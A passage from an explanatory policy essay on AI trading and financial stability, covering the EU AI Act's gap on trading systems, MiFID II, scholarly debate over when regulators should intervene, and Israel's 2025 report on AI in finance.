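The trigger is hard to design, though. If the central bank publishes it, firms may take more risk because they know when help will come, and trading programs may trade in anticipation of a rescue. If the central bank keeps it secret, the facility is less reassuring. An automatic system could also respond to faulty data or lend to firms that are insolvent rather than merely short of cash. And because central banks lend mainly to banks, the money may not reach an investment fund that has to sell.

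### The gap in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, the first broad law on AI, imposes its main duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are judging people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risks and setting prices for people's life and health insurance. Trading is not on the list. The Act classes systems mainly by whether they could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and a trading program does not decide whether a particular person gets a loan.

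The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The delay does not affect trading, which the duties do not cover.

The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, including harm to public health, security or society as a whole. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That test does not consider how many banks use a model, if any, so a small trading model shared by ten banks could endanger the financial system while falling far below the threshold.

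Keller and colleagues argue that the draft Act was wrong to leave out financial systemic risk. The final version kept the draft's focus on individuals. The draft let regulators consider how many people an AI system might harm, but Keller and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because losses in a financial crisis spread from one firm to another, and similar models can expose many firms to the same shock.

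The best defence of the Act is that financial law already deals with the problem. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, has rules for firms that use algorithmic trading and for the exchanges that host it, and the EU's market abuse rules cover manipulation by algorithms. Adding AI rules to these could burden firms without making anyone safer. Keller and colleagues accept that MiFID II addresses some of the risk from algorithmic trading, but say it doesn't address other risks from AI, such as firms' dependence on the same suppliers. They also find it odd that the Act regulates credit scoring to prevent discrimination but ignores how the same systems could harm financial stability.

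A May 2025 post on the Oxford law faculty's blog proposes bringing the Act's risk-based approach into trading law. According to the post, the Act's duties on risk management, data, documentation, transparency and human oversight are more detailed than the matching requirements in MiFID II. Risk-based rules would require regulators to define and rank the uses of AI in trading unambiguously.

Such rules might prevent another badly designed program like the one that set off the 2010 crash, but they would do little about monoculture, because several firms could run the same model even if each documented it perfectly and had a person oversee it. Keller and colleagues even worry that uniform requirements across the EU could make AI systems more alike. They would have preferred a broader definition of high risk, but concede that the Act may not have been the right place to deal with financial stability.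 They also recommend strengthening macroprudential tools, which fits the problem better.

### When to intervene

Under Jabotinsky's threshold for cryptocurrencies, regulators would wait for signs of growing systemic risk before going beyond anti-fraud measures. Hilary Allen, an American legal scholar, argues for acting earlier on financial algorithms as a precaution, because a financial collapse could do enormous harm even if nobody can predict or quantify it precisely. She thinks regulators concerned with stability should look at new technologies and business models as they arise.

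The disagreement depends partly on whether regulators would notice in time that the threshold had been reached. For crypto, Jabotinsky and Sarel use market size and links to the rest of finance as indicators, and both are at least partly visible from outside. The similarity of private trading models is much harder to observe, and the ESRB's committee puts the difficulty of monitoring AI first among the features that could worsen systemic risk. This supports Allen's case for precaution. But an early rule that pushed firms towards one approved design could create the monoculture it was meant to prevent.

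Regulators could sensibly start by requiring large firms to report which models, data and suppliers they depend on. This requirement would be much easier to reverse than a ban or a capital charge, and would give regulators the information they need to apply Jabotinsky's threshold. It would not satisfy Allen if regulators waited for a crisis before using that information.

Hertig (2022) thinks AI is unlikely to increase systemic risk. In *The Political Economy of AI-Driven Financial Supervision*, a European Corporate Governance Institute paper, he expects AI to improve risk management and make enforcement cheaper, but thinks it unlikely to help much in handling a crisis. Meng and Chen's *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* concludes that AI does increase systemic risk, though its estimates are shaky.

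Hertig expects state regulation to turn slowly towards systemic issues as firms manage more of their everyday risks themselves. He also warns that technologically advanced firms will find ways to game the rules, a concern close to Clayton and Coppola's. His forecast dates from 2022, before large language models came into wide use, so it is weak evidence about today's systems.

Israel has so far chosen a light approach. In December 2025 a team from its justice and finance ministries, financial regulators and competition authority completed a report on AI in finance, *בינה מלאכותית בסקטור הפיננסי* (2025), available from the Bank of Israel. The report lists financial stability among the challenges particular to the sector and includes a chapter on it, as well as a separate explanation of flash crashes.

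The team generally recommends encouraging the use of AI and, for now, relying on soft and flexible rules in each sector. It wants regulators to add rules only where circumstances justify them, in proportion to the risk and in line with practice abroad. It reasons that finance is already closely supervised and that firms are adopting AI slowly. For stability, this suggests adapting existing supervision before setting hard limits on shared models. The recommendation is close to Cohen and Jabotinsky's warning about strict rules early in a technology's life.

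The team defines AI broadly enough to include trading programs, since the definition covers systems whose output may affect investors, customers or the supervised firm's own activities. But the team recommends real-time human involvement only for high-risk decisions that matter to an individual. A trading program could therefore meet the definition without needing a person to approve its orders, even if many other firms were using the same program.
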